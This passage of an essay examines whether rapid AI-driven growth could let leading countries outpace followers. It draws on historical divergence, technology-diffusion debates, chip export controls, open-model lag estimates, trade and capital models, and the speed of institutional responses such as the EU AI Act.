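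However, most discoveries are not secret. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which also helps its competitors.

Suppose the leader has 130 ideas and the follower 100, and the follower gains ten a year. Progress then speeds up tenfold. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year but keeps ten of them secret, so the follower gains only the 90 public ones.

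| | Before the speed-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's ideas | 130 | 230 |
| Follower's ideas | 100 | 190 |
| Lead in ideas | 30 | 40 |
| Ideas the follower gains each year | 10 | 90 |
| Lead in time | 3 years | 5 months |

The leader is further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by about 85%. To stay three years ahead, it would need a lead of 270 ideas instead of 40.

When the leader's output doubles every year, a follower that starts with 49% of world output ends with 41% if it is five months late and 11% if it is three years late.

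Kokotajlo accepts that power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. But in the example, the leader's relative lead in ideas also shrinks, from 30% more than the follower to 21% more.

He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if progress were fast enough, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. But he gave up the claim that such a lead would probably last. He allowed an exception for a single company that did 30% of the important research, which he thinks would probably be enough.

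In the example, this guess holds only if progress is extremely fast. With progress ten times as fast and 30 secret ideas a year instead of ten, the leader would be ten months ahead after a year, but it would need to be three years ahead. With progress a hundred times as fast and 30% of it secret, the leader would be nearly six months ahead after a year and would need a lead of less than four months.

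Christiano doubted that a company could pull far ahead. He thought that a company that refused to sell its technology would earn less than its competitors, afford less computing power, and fall behind. To outspend everyone else, it would already have to make up a large part of the world economy. But he agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. A government can also pay for secret research out of taxes, so it doesn't need to sell the results. His doubts therefore apply least to a large country or an alliance, which is also the kind of leader that matters most for shares of world output.

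### Smaller gains for each new leader

The economist Robin Hanson comes to a more reassuring conclusion from a much longer record. In 2008 he compared the major accelerations of growth since the first animals and asked how much the groups that started each one had gained. Overcoming Bias' *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on his blog, gives these estimates:

| Transition | What became of those who started it |
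|---|---|
| Human brains | A few thousand people at most were the ancestors of everyone alive today |
| Farming | Invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
| Industry | Western Europeans of 1500, then 18% of the world's people, have probably contributed no more than half of today's population |

Hanson concludes that Western Europeans multiplied their share of humanity by less than 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is 2.8, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) He hopes the pattern will continue. *Outside View of Singularity*, which he wrote for Overcoming Bias the next day, offers three explanations for it.

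Hanson's first explanation is that growth has sped up more than reproduction. If a leader's advantage lasts a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, it now lasts fewer generations, so the leader's descendants have less time to multiply. He also thinks better communication has helped other groups survive. When groups could not learn from one another, a new skill could spread only if the people who had it displaced those who didn't, whereas the farmers' neighbours took up farming themselves and survived. His last explanation is that economies have become more interdependent, which makes it harder for one to displace the rest. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, but Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders.

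Maddison's figures support the point about Britain. It produced 23% of Western Europe's output in 1820, 27% in 1870 and 25% in 1913, even as Western Europe's share of world output rose from 23% to 33%.

The main weakness is that Hanson counts descendants, though he concedes that Western Europe gained more in GDP. Even if Western Europeans' descendants did go from 18% of humanity to half, their odds would have risen less than fivefold in 500 years, while China and India's odds in world output fell tenfold in 130 years. Counting people would be even less informative in an automated economy, where growth comes from machines, because a follower could keep its entire population and still lose nearly all of its share of world output.

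His explanations may also not apply equally well to AI. Hanson says that the explanation about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and software can copy itself in minutes. He considers the other two more robust. But a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that others could see how farms and factories worked and imitate them, while a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers.

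Hanson expected the next transition to bring a doubling time of a week to a month. If output doubled every month, a follower 3.3 months late would lose as much ground as China and India did. He also predicted that inequality would stay moderate, which at that speed would require followers to copy the leader within weeks.

### Britain's attempt to keep its machines

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop such copying. Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). A 1718 act targeted people who recruited artisans for foreign employers, and a 1749 act extended the ban to every kind of manufacture. Recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and artisans who left could lose their nationality and property.

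The laws did not stop people or designs from leaving. About a thousand British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for the United States after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American merchant, obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–11. In 1824, a speaker in the House of Commons complained that even fines of £500 could not keep artisans at home, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

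Parliament legalised their emigration that year but kept the ban on exporting many machines. The government could license exceptions, and it refused only about a tenth of applications between 1825 and 1843. Smugglers handled much of the rest. In the 1841 Hansard debate, Mark Philips, MP for Manchester, described an exporter who had shipped 500 blades for finishing woollen cloth under the label "Chaff Cutters". He quoted the machine-makers' estimate that smuggling all the equipment for a cotton mill added 25% to its price. The machine-makers wanted the ban lifted, so they had a reason to stress how badly it worked, but exporters evidently treated it more as a tax than as a barrier. The ban had also helped to create foreign competitors, and Philips reported that their workshops could now undercut smuggled British machines.

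Parliament abolished the controls on machinery in 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes from government records that the policy had become increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

To explain why no country built up a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo mentions that these bans failed. But Britain's lead in some industries lasted about that long, even though its secrets leaked. British ironmaking was perhaps 35 years ahead of French ironmaking in 1817, when the ironmaster Georges Dufaud came from France to tour the works of South Wales. He hired Welsh workers and copied their methods, yet told a French government inquiry in the late 1820s that his French workers still wasted more fuel and iron than British workers did. The British workers had learned the trade as children, and he expected French workers to match them only once they had learned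 it as children too.

Textile manufacturers had relied on this kind of experience from early on. Juhász (2014) quotes two cotton makers, Joseph Smith and Robert Peel, who said in 1786 that foreigners might soon obtain their machines but that Britain's greater experience would still protect it. Jeremy describes how, in 1783, a machine builder in Philadelphia failed to assemble an imported spinning mule, one of the most advanced machines of the time. In the 1820s, British engineers still disagreed about what a copier needed. Some in London thought encyclopaedia drawings were enough, while manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow insisted that a full-size machine was necessary.

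A leader whose secrets leak can still stay ahead for decades if followers are slow to learn how to use them. AI could remove much of this delay. One trained robot's skills could be loaded into all the others, so a factory owner would not have to wait for a new generation of workers to grow up. That would help only followers with access to the robots and the software.

### Factories abroad and secrets at home

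In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that accelerating growth could let one country outgrow the world, and he sees copying as the strongest objection. Followers can start from the leader's products and publications instead of making each discovery themselves. In his example, OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

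His main reason for expecting AI to spread is that it would need things the leading country doesn't have. Suppose American companies develop AI that can do any office or research job. To earn the most from it, they would need factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. An American company might sell its AI's services to a German manufacturer, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots in their existing factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany. Much of the resulting growth would count towards German GDP, even if the American company took a large part of the profit.

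The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore thinks holding back the spread of AI would take a large, coordinated effort. Forethought suggests this could happen if a small group seized power and set out to dominate the world economy or, more likely, if the United States and its allies extended their existing restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

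Kokotajlo replies that secrets leak far more from an economy than from an AI project. Britain had to watch thousands of workshops and every port, while an AI company only has to guard what its own researchers know. In a later exchange with Davidson, he adds that once AI did the research, there would be no employees left to bribe or hire away. Human engineers abroad would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete.

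Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thinks technology spreads mainly through sales and publications. He also pointed out that foreign engineers would have AI too. If AI makes invention a hundred times faster, it should speed up imitation, which is easier, by about as much.

The disagreement therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. Davidson accepted that a follower six months behind could be too slow to copy anything useful while AI was rapidly improving its own software. Once that improvement slowed, the follower would soon have comparable AI, and the outcome would then depend on how far the leader's factories had multiplied in the meantime. If they doubled every year, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's would grow 1.4-fold in six months, a modest loss for the follower. If they doubled every three months, the ratio would grow fourfold, and if they doubled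 every month, 64-fold. Kokotajlo expects growth closer to the faster cases, while Davidson is less confident that factories could multiply so quickly so soon.

The leader would also find it hard to do without some foreign companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the leader offered it poor terms, ASML could wait a few months and work with the follower instead.

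### How far the followers trail today

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly followers now catch up in software. The best of them come mostly from China, while the best closed models are mostly American. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects several estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

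| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Finding and exploiting security flaws | 6–7 months |

The table doesn't show that the lag is growing, because the later estimates cover narrower abilities. The UK AI Security Institute also put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

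Open models used to take longer to match leading closed models. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, finds that they did not match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, within seven months. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and larger afterwards.

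The lag also depends on the test. The same comparison puts open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The longer figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. The results for Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, also call for caution. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, but Moonshot published those results itself.

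Lags based on release dates also leave out the time companies spend using a new model internally before they sell it. If leading companies started keeping their best models to themselves, as Kokotajlo imagined, the true lead could grow without changing these estimates.

Epoch AI measures the gap in both time and capability, much like Kokotajlo's two kinds of lead. It combines many tests into a single index, and the four-month lag of May 2026 equalled eight points on that index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4.

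At this rate, the best models gain about two points a month. At ten times that pace, open models would be 12 days behind if the gap stayed at eight points, or 80 points behind if the lag stayed at four months. The record so far doesn't show which is more likely, because progress didn't clearly speed up between the two estimates. The earlier one, from October 2025, was seven points and three months in Epoch AI's index, which is also about two points a month.

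A four-month lag would only slightly reduce a follower's share of output at most of the growth rates people discuss. If the leader's output doubled every year and the follower automated four months later, the follower's share would fall from 49% to 43%. The follower would lose as much as China and India did only if the leader's output doubled about every five weeks. But automating an economy takes more than a model, and a country can download a model without having the chips to run it.

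### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions are the closest modern equivalent of Britain's ban on exporting machinery, and they should be easier to enforce. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* notes that smugglers once loaded heavy machinery at major British ports and could buy insurance against getting caught. Today, many foreign companies obey American rules because they fear the penalties. Chips are also much harder to copy than a spinning jenny, since the equipment that makes them has thousands of parts, some of which only a few companies in other countries can produce.

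It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China down, because nobody knows how good its models would be without them. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index. (Epoch AI describes its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.) A shortage of chips may have forced Moonshot to use less computing power, but it did not leave the company years behind. Part of the reduction probably came from methods that others had already worked out. Forethought notes that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques for R1.

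Chip controls might also encourage Chinese companies to make the equipment themselves, the same side effect that Britain's ban had. If those companies succeeded, the controls would delay China for a few years and then lose most of their effect. If they failed, the delay could matter more as AI took over more work, because running millions of AI workers takes far more chips than training one model.

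In an economy where AI did most of the work, the supply of chips would limit how much work AI could do. Suppose both countries' stocks of chips doubled every year and the follower had a tenth as many as the leader. The follower would need 3.3 years to reach the leader's present stock, even if its models were only four months behind.

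## Whether those who lose share still become richer

While China and India were losing most of their share of world output, their people grew hardly any richer. In Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars, income per person fell from $600 in 1820 to $448 in 1950 in China and rose from $533 to $619 in India, while the world average more than tripled, from $667 to $2,113. The two countries' output grew more slowly than their population, which rose by about half. By 2008, income per person was 15 times its 1950 level in China and nearly five times in India. China was back at about nine-tenths of the world average, where it had been in 1820. But a country can become richer while losing share, as India did between 1950 and 1973, when its share fell from 4.2% to 3.1% and its income per person rose by 38%.

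At AI-era growth rates, a follower country could gain from its own late growth, cheaper imports, owning capital in the leading countries, or gifts, though any of these could fail.

### Growth that comes late

In Latham-Proença's central case, poorer countries automate ten years after the leaders but eventually get the same boost to growth. The table applies his equations to the poorer countries' average income of $4,200 per person.

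| Years since the leaders began to automate | Income without AI | Income with AI ten years late | Income with AI on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| 10 | $5,400 | $5,400 | $7,600 |
| 15 | $6,100 | $6,400 | $16,900 |
| 20 | $6,900 | $9,700 | $42,700 |
| 25 | $7,800 | $21,800 | $107,700 |

After 25 years, the average person in a follower country has 5.2 times today's income, and nearly three times what they would have had without AI. That is far better than what happened in China and India between 1820 and 1950. But in year 15, when the leaders have finished automating, the followers' income is only about 4% higher than it would have been without AI, and more than two-thirds of the total rise comes in the last five years.

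The gain also depends on how much work the followers automate. If they stopped at half of the work their people do now, their income in year 25 would be about $11,600 instead of $21,800.

IMF economists doubt that access to AI will be enough. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, say that countries below a certain threshold of education and skills also need cheaper ways to learn and apply the technology. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect AI to raise growth more in advanced economies than in low-income ones, even if the poorer countries become better prepared and get more access to data and technology.

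### Savings that leave the country

Latham-Proença leaves out trade, capital flows and the ownership of machines, any of which, he acknowledges, could narrow or widen the gap. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) includes all three in a model of two regions, one advanced and one developing. GDP per person is 15 times as high in the advanced region, roughly the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Both regions produce goods with workers, ordinary capital and "robots", meaning any machine or software that can replace workers. AI doubles the productivity of robots in both regions over four years.

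Companies use more robots where wages are higher:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

Both ratios compare the advanced region with the developing one, and σ measures how easily robots can replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the advanced region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher wage went with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker. From this and similar evidence, Alonso and colleagues suggest that σ lies between 1.5 and 3. (Robots are not confined to the richest countries, though. Middle-income countries had about 5% of the world's industrial robots in 2010 and almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.)

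When σ is 1, AI raises GDP by the same percentage in both regions. When σ is 3, it eventually raises GDP by 39% in the advanced region and by much less in the developing one, because a region with very few robots gains little when robots improve.

GDP in the developing region falls at first. Returns on robots in the advanced region are so high that people in the developing region lend their savings there instead of investing at home, so the developing region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time. Wages initially fall in both regions, but they fall further and recover later in the developing one.

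The fall in GDP overstates the harm, because people in the developing region earn interest on the savings they lend abroad. In the long run, this lets them consume more than their region produces. A government that stopped savings from leaving would avoid most of the fall in GDP, but its people would lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. However, Alonso and colleagues treat each region as a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital. In a real country, the people who can lend abroad are mostly not the ones whose wages fall.

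These effects are small compared with the Great Divergence. If everyone else's output rose by 39% and a follower's stayed the same, the follower's share would fall from 49% to 41%. But these figures are for a single doubling of robot productivity, and growth of tens of percent a year would probably involve many doublings.

### Owning part of the leader's economy

A country's income can hold up much better than its GDP if its people own property abroad.

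Suppose a country produces 20 of the world's 100 units of output. Over ten years, its output rises fivefold, to 100, while everyone else's rises from 80 to 4,900. The country has grown at a continuously compounded rate of 16% a year and the others at 41%, a gap of 25 points. Its share of world output has fallen from 20% to 2%, but if its population hasn't changed, its output per person is five times as high.

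Now suppose its people also own shares abroad that entitle them to 5% of everything the other countries produce. At the start, this adds four units to the 20 they produce at home. Ten years later, it adds 245 units to the 100 produced at home, so most of their income comes from abroad. They receive 6.9% of world income, even though their country produces only 2% of world output. To keep a 5% stake as the other economies grew, they would have to reinvest the same share of their returns as the other owners, so they couldn't spend all of this income.

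Writers disagree about whether a stake like this would last. L Rudolf L argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that people who own a lot of capital when machines replace labour will keep their advantage permanently, because nobody else will be able to work their way up. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to his essay, summarises the argument that investors might all earn the same return because AI would advise them about equally well. A follower that already owned a large stake could then keep it.

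Trammell and Patel expect the shares to diverge instead. The rich tend to save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so they think full automation would probably make inequality keep growing, in favour of the most patient and sophisticated investors. Investors abroad may also be unable to buy into the fastest-growing companies, since many new companies don't sell stock to the public.

In either case, people need some savings to begin with. An investment of $1,000 that doubled every year would be worth about $1 million after ten years, but many people in poorer countries have nothing to invest. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if AI takes people's jobs, those with little savings at the time will have no way to support themselves afterwards.

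A government could invest on its people's behalf. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) propose national funds that receive shares from companies in return for government help or publicly funded research. This would work best in the countries where the AI companies are based. A follower's government would usually have to buy its shares at the market price, and the leader's government would decide whether foreigners could own them and how heavily to tax the returns.

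### Cheaper imports and cheaper exports

People without capital could still benefit if the leader's factories made goods cheaper. Suppose a country sells shirts for $5 each and buys solar panels for $100, so it has to export 20 shirts for every panel. If automation cuts the price of a panel to $10, the country has to export only two. But if automation abroad also cuts the price of a shirt to 25 cents, it has to export 40. The benefit therefore depends on the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, which economists call its terms of trade.

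In a second version of their model, Alonso and colleagues assume that robots replace only unskilled workers. About 30% of workers in the advanced region have more than a secondary education, compared with 2% in the developing region, so the developing region specialises in goods that need mostly unskilled labour. Robots make those goods cheaper. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the price of the developing region's exports falls so far that its GDP per person declines permanently.

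Alonso and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if machines replaced skilled workers instead. The goods that poorer countries specialise in would then become relatively more expensive. This scenario is arguably closer to the present situation, because AI is better at office work than at farming or sewing. Poorer countries might therefore gain from trade at first and lose later, once capable robots became cheap.

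Korinek and Stiglitz use a simpler model to show how a country that lives on its labour can become poorer as the world becomes richer. World output depends on capital K and labour L:

output = K^α × L^(1 − α)

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest goes to workers. This makes the wage

wage = (1 − α) × (K / L)^α

Automation raises α, capital's share of income. Suppose there are two units of capital per worker, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. (Korinek and Stiglitz choose the units so that companies adopt the new technology only if there is more than one unit of capital per worker.) Output per worker rises from 1.32 to 1.41, or 7%, but the wage falls from 0.79 to 0.71, or 11%. A country that exports only the products of its labour loses 11% of its income, and most of the gain goes to owners of capital in other countries.

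The fall in wages need not last, because better machines encourage investment, and more capital per worker raises wages. Even if α rose to 0.9, the wage would return to its original level once capital per worker had grown fivefold. If capital doubled every year, that would take about 2.3 years, so very fast growth could shorten the period of lower wages.

This recovery depends on production still needing people. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that can replace workers completely. Wages then cannot rise above the cost of using a machine for the same work, and if natural resources are scarce, their owners receive all the long-run gains from higher productivity.

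That would help followers with copper or rare earths to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI might hurt countries that export resources such as oil by helping others use less of them. But an economy that doubled every year would have to halve its use of a material per unit of output every year just to keep its demand constant. At that growth rate, exporters of scarce materials would probably do well for a time, while countries with only labour to sell would be in the weakest position.

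### The low-wage route to industry

Countries with little except labour have industrialised before. Half a century ago, foreign advisers told South Korea that it was best suited to growing rice, but it chose manufacturing. Like much of East Asia, it began with simple goods that needed cheap labour and moved on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the one development model that has proved enormously successful over the past fifty years. Export factories gave these countries jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and skills that they used in later industries.

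AI could close this route by making cheap labour less valuable. If Binder's $30,000 robot worked around the clock for three years, it would cost about $1.14 an hour before electricity and repairs. A person working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn about $2,300. If a robot at home cost so little, a company would have little reason to move a factory abroad to save on wages, and it might bring back factories it had already moved.

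The timing is particularly bad for Africa. Alonso and colleagues cite a projection that Africa will supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. African governments had hoped that factories would come to the continent as Chinese wages rose.

Korinek and Stiglitz describe an even worse outcome for a crowded country that exports manufactured goods to pay for food. If machines elsewhere made the same goods more cheaply, its factory wages could fall below the cost of feeding a worker. They expect China to avoid such problems and perhaps to be among the winners, because it no longer depends on cheap labour.

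They suggest that other countries look to farming and services. AI can advise farmers on local soil and weather, and tourists may still prefer to be looked after by people. They also suggest call centres, though AI is well suited to that work. None of these has yet made a large country rich the way manufacturing did, so a country that missed the low-wage route might have to depend more on what others gave it.

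### Gifts from the leader

Very fast growth could make enormous gifts affordable. L Rudolf L imagines that Americans who care about people abroad give away 1% of the country's billionaire wealth. After that wealth had doubled 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, the 1% would be enough to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take 16 years if wealth doubled every year, or about 62 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's automated economy.

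But sixteen doublings may be more than Earth can support. The rough energy limit of 500-fold growth allows only about nine, after which the same 1% would pay each person about $3,900. That is a little less than one year's income in Latham-Proença's follower countries. The true figure might be higher, because L Rudolf L measures wealth by how much of what people need it can buy, and that could grow faster than energy use.

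A widening gap also makes it easier for the leaders to help the countries that fall behind. In the earlier example of a country whose share fell from 20% to 2%, doubling its income at the start would have cost the others a quarter of their output. Ten years later it would cost them 2%. That is still a much larger share than rich countries give in foreign aid today, but the others would be about 60 times as rich as they were at the start, even after paying it.

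The main obstacle is political. A government can tax its own country's winners to compensate the losers, but no institution can do this on a large scale between countries. L Rudolf L expects that even countries paying their own citizens a basic income would struggle to extend it to foreigners.

He also thinks people would have less power to demand a share. Since the Industrial Revolution, governments have benefited from keeping their people educated and prosperous, because strong states have needed skilled workers. Workers could also strike. If AI did the work, governments would lose much of this incentive and strikes would lose their force. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that this could happen in poorer countries before workers there win the rights and protections that workers in rich countries gained during the twentieth century.

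Workers in a follower country would lose bargaining power abroad as well. Foreign companies would no longer need them, and rich countries would have less economic reason to admit them as migrants. The follower country's government could still bargain with minerals or land that the leader needed, but without these it would have to rely mainly on goodwill.

### What a smaller share can buy

People whose income rises fivefold may not be able to buy five times as much of everything. The table continues the example of the country whose output rises fivefold while world output rises 50-fold. In this example, people have no income from abroad, and prices are relative to those of machine-made goods.

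| What people buy | Change in relative price | Amount the country can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made goods, such as cars and medicines | None | 5 times as much |
| Local services that still need people, such as haircuts | Rises 5-fold with local incomes | The same amount |
| Land and minerals in fixed supply, sold worldwide | Rises 50-fold with world income | A tenth as much |

The last row follows from the country's share of world income. If the supply of something is fixed and its price rises in line with world income, a country whose share falls tenfold can buy only a tenth as much of it as before.

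Suppose a household in this country spends 20% of its income on goods in fixed supply and the rest on machine-made goods. One common way to measure the change in its living standard is to multiply the changes in the two amounts, using the share of spending on each as an exponent:

5^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 2.3

The household's income is five times as high, but it is only 2.3 times as well off. If it spent 41% on goods in fixed supply, it would be no better off than before, and if it spent half, it would be about 30% worse off.

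This is a pessimistic case. People who already owned land could sell it for 50 times the old price, so the losses would fall on tenants and first-time home buyers. A government could also prevent foreigners from buying land, which would keep its price closer to local incomes. Food might become cheaper even if farmland became more expensive, because machines could grow more on each hectare. But if data centres, solar farms and mines competed with people for the same land and energy, the poorest households would have the most to lose.

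Military strength and political influence depend even more directly on a country's share of world output. An army whose equipment grew fivefold would be weaker than before against rivals whose equipment grew 60-fold. Korinek and Stiglitz note that powerful countries already set most of the international rules on tax, patents and trade, and that developing countries have little say in them.

A follower would lose much of this influence before it became much richer. By year 20 of Latham-Proença's central case, followers have suffered more than nine-tenths of the relative decline that the delay causes, while their income has only a little more than doubled. They would then negotiate for robots, energy and foreign investment from a much weaker position than today. Some of those negotiations could have permanent results. If countries divided the resources of space in proportion to their output,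 as Davidson imagines, the country in the example would receive 2% instead of 20%, even though its people were five times as rich.

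## Institutions that respond at their old speed

A government whose country is losing share of world output has to notice the loss, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Governments had decades to do this during the Great Divergence, when the growth gap was about 1.8 percentage points a year. A country would lose the same share about 11 times as fast with a gap of 20 points, and about 56 times as fast with a gap of 100 points. If its government took as long to respond as governments did then, the country would lose far more before the response began.

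### China after the First Opium War

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. In a book published in 1843, the Chinese scholar Wei Yuan urged China to learn the foreigners' skills to subdue them, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese culture. But the imperial court did not approve a programme of this kind until 1861, after losing a second war and while fighting the Taiping Rebellion. This programme, the Self-Strengthening Movement, built arsenals, shipyards and schools with foreign help.

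Roughly 20 years passed between the First Opium War and the Self-Strengthening Movement. At the historical gap in growth rates, a follower's share of world output falls from 49% to 40% in that time. If the gap were 20 percentage points, the follower would have to begin its response within about 22 months to lose no more than that. At 100 points, it would have about four months. If it still took 20 years to begin responding at a gap of 20 points, its share would fall below 2%.

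China also needed much longer than 20 years to respond effectively. The arsenal in Shanghai did not produce modern rifles until 1871, and they were worse than imported ones and cost more. *Ideology and the Contours of Economic Changes in Modern China during 1850-1950* (Ma, 2021) follows the reformer Liang Qichao in dividing the response into stages. China first imported machines and weapons. It began to import institutions, such as Western forms of government, law and business, only after Japan defeated it in 1895. That was 53 years after the first defeat, equivalent to nearly five years at a gap of 20 points or 11 months at 100 points. Even then the economy changed slowly, because its modern part was so small. Modern factories grew by 8% a year between 1912 and 1936 but still produced only 3.4% of China's output in the 1930s.

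Japan responded faster than China. It began its Meiji reforms in 1868, 26 years after a Chinese defeat that had alarmed Japanese elites. With a gap in growth rates of 100 percentage points, the equivalent delay would be less than six months. By the 1930s, Japanese income per person was about three times China's. Ma estimates that incomes in the two countries were about equal in 1850, though other historians think Japan was already well ahead.

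Ma attributes China's delay largely to a failure to recognise the crisis. The Qing dynasty had been so successful in the eighteenth century, and suppressed dissent so thoroughly, that its officials kept their faith in the old system even after a humiliating defeat. The later defeat of 1895 had more effect, partly because Japan had by then shown that an Asian country could modernise. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* proposes another explanation, in which the arrival of Western powers gave small states a clear reason to centralise and modernise but placed conflicting demands on large ones. If so, size itself may slow a country's response, which would hurt the economies with the most share to lose.

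### Five years for a European law

Governments today have far better information than the Qing court, but they can still take years to act. The European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The table pairs dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the share of world output a follower would still have on each date if it had started with 50% in April 2021.

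| Step | Date | Share at a gap of 2 points (%) | 20 points (%) | 50 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| National governments agree their position | December 2022 | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Governments and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 49 | 37 | 21 |
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | 48 | 34 | 16 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 48 | 30 | 11 |
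| Commission can enforce those rules | August 2026 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

If the follower's growth rate is two percentage points below the leader's, which is close to the historical gap, its share of world output falls by less than three percentage points during five years of lawmaking. If the gap is 50 points, the follower loses most of its share before the law can be enforced. The EU has about 14% of world output, and over the same five years its share would fall to 5% with a gap of 20 points and to 1% with a gap of 50.

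These figures show only how much of its share of world output Europe would lose during a process of that length, since the AI Act was never meant to protect that share. Part of the length was also deliberate, because the law gave companies a year after it entered into force before the rules for general-purpose models applied, and another year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission used the second year to discuss compliance with the companies, most of which had signed a voluntary code, so the law had some influence before August 2026.

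European lawmakers can also move faster. In 2026 they amended the Act, going from the national governments' position to final approval in three and a half months. The same steps had taken over 17 months for the original law. The amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but it also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, and postponing rules is probably easier to agree on than writing them.

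### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse worry about this mismatch between technology and institutions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. On the trends they describe, each year the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and AI becomes about ten times as efficient, so the number of AIs doing research could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

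A tenfold acceleration is close to the factor of 11 for a growth gap of 20 points, although it describes technology rather than shares of output. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed; if they sped up tenfold too, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch between people and events to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

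They apply the same factor to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks". At 56 times the speed, the crisis would have lasted about five and a half hours.

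The economist Robin Hanson thinks the biggest gains from the next acceleration of growth may go to places that can change their laws quickly. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he estimates that the transition to the new growth rate would take about five years, roughly as long as the AI Act took. The new industries would break many existing rules, so places that consult many interested groups for years before making even a small change would miss much of the growth. He expects places to do better if companies can start new ventures without permission, or can get the law changed by persuading a few decision-makers.

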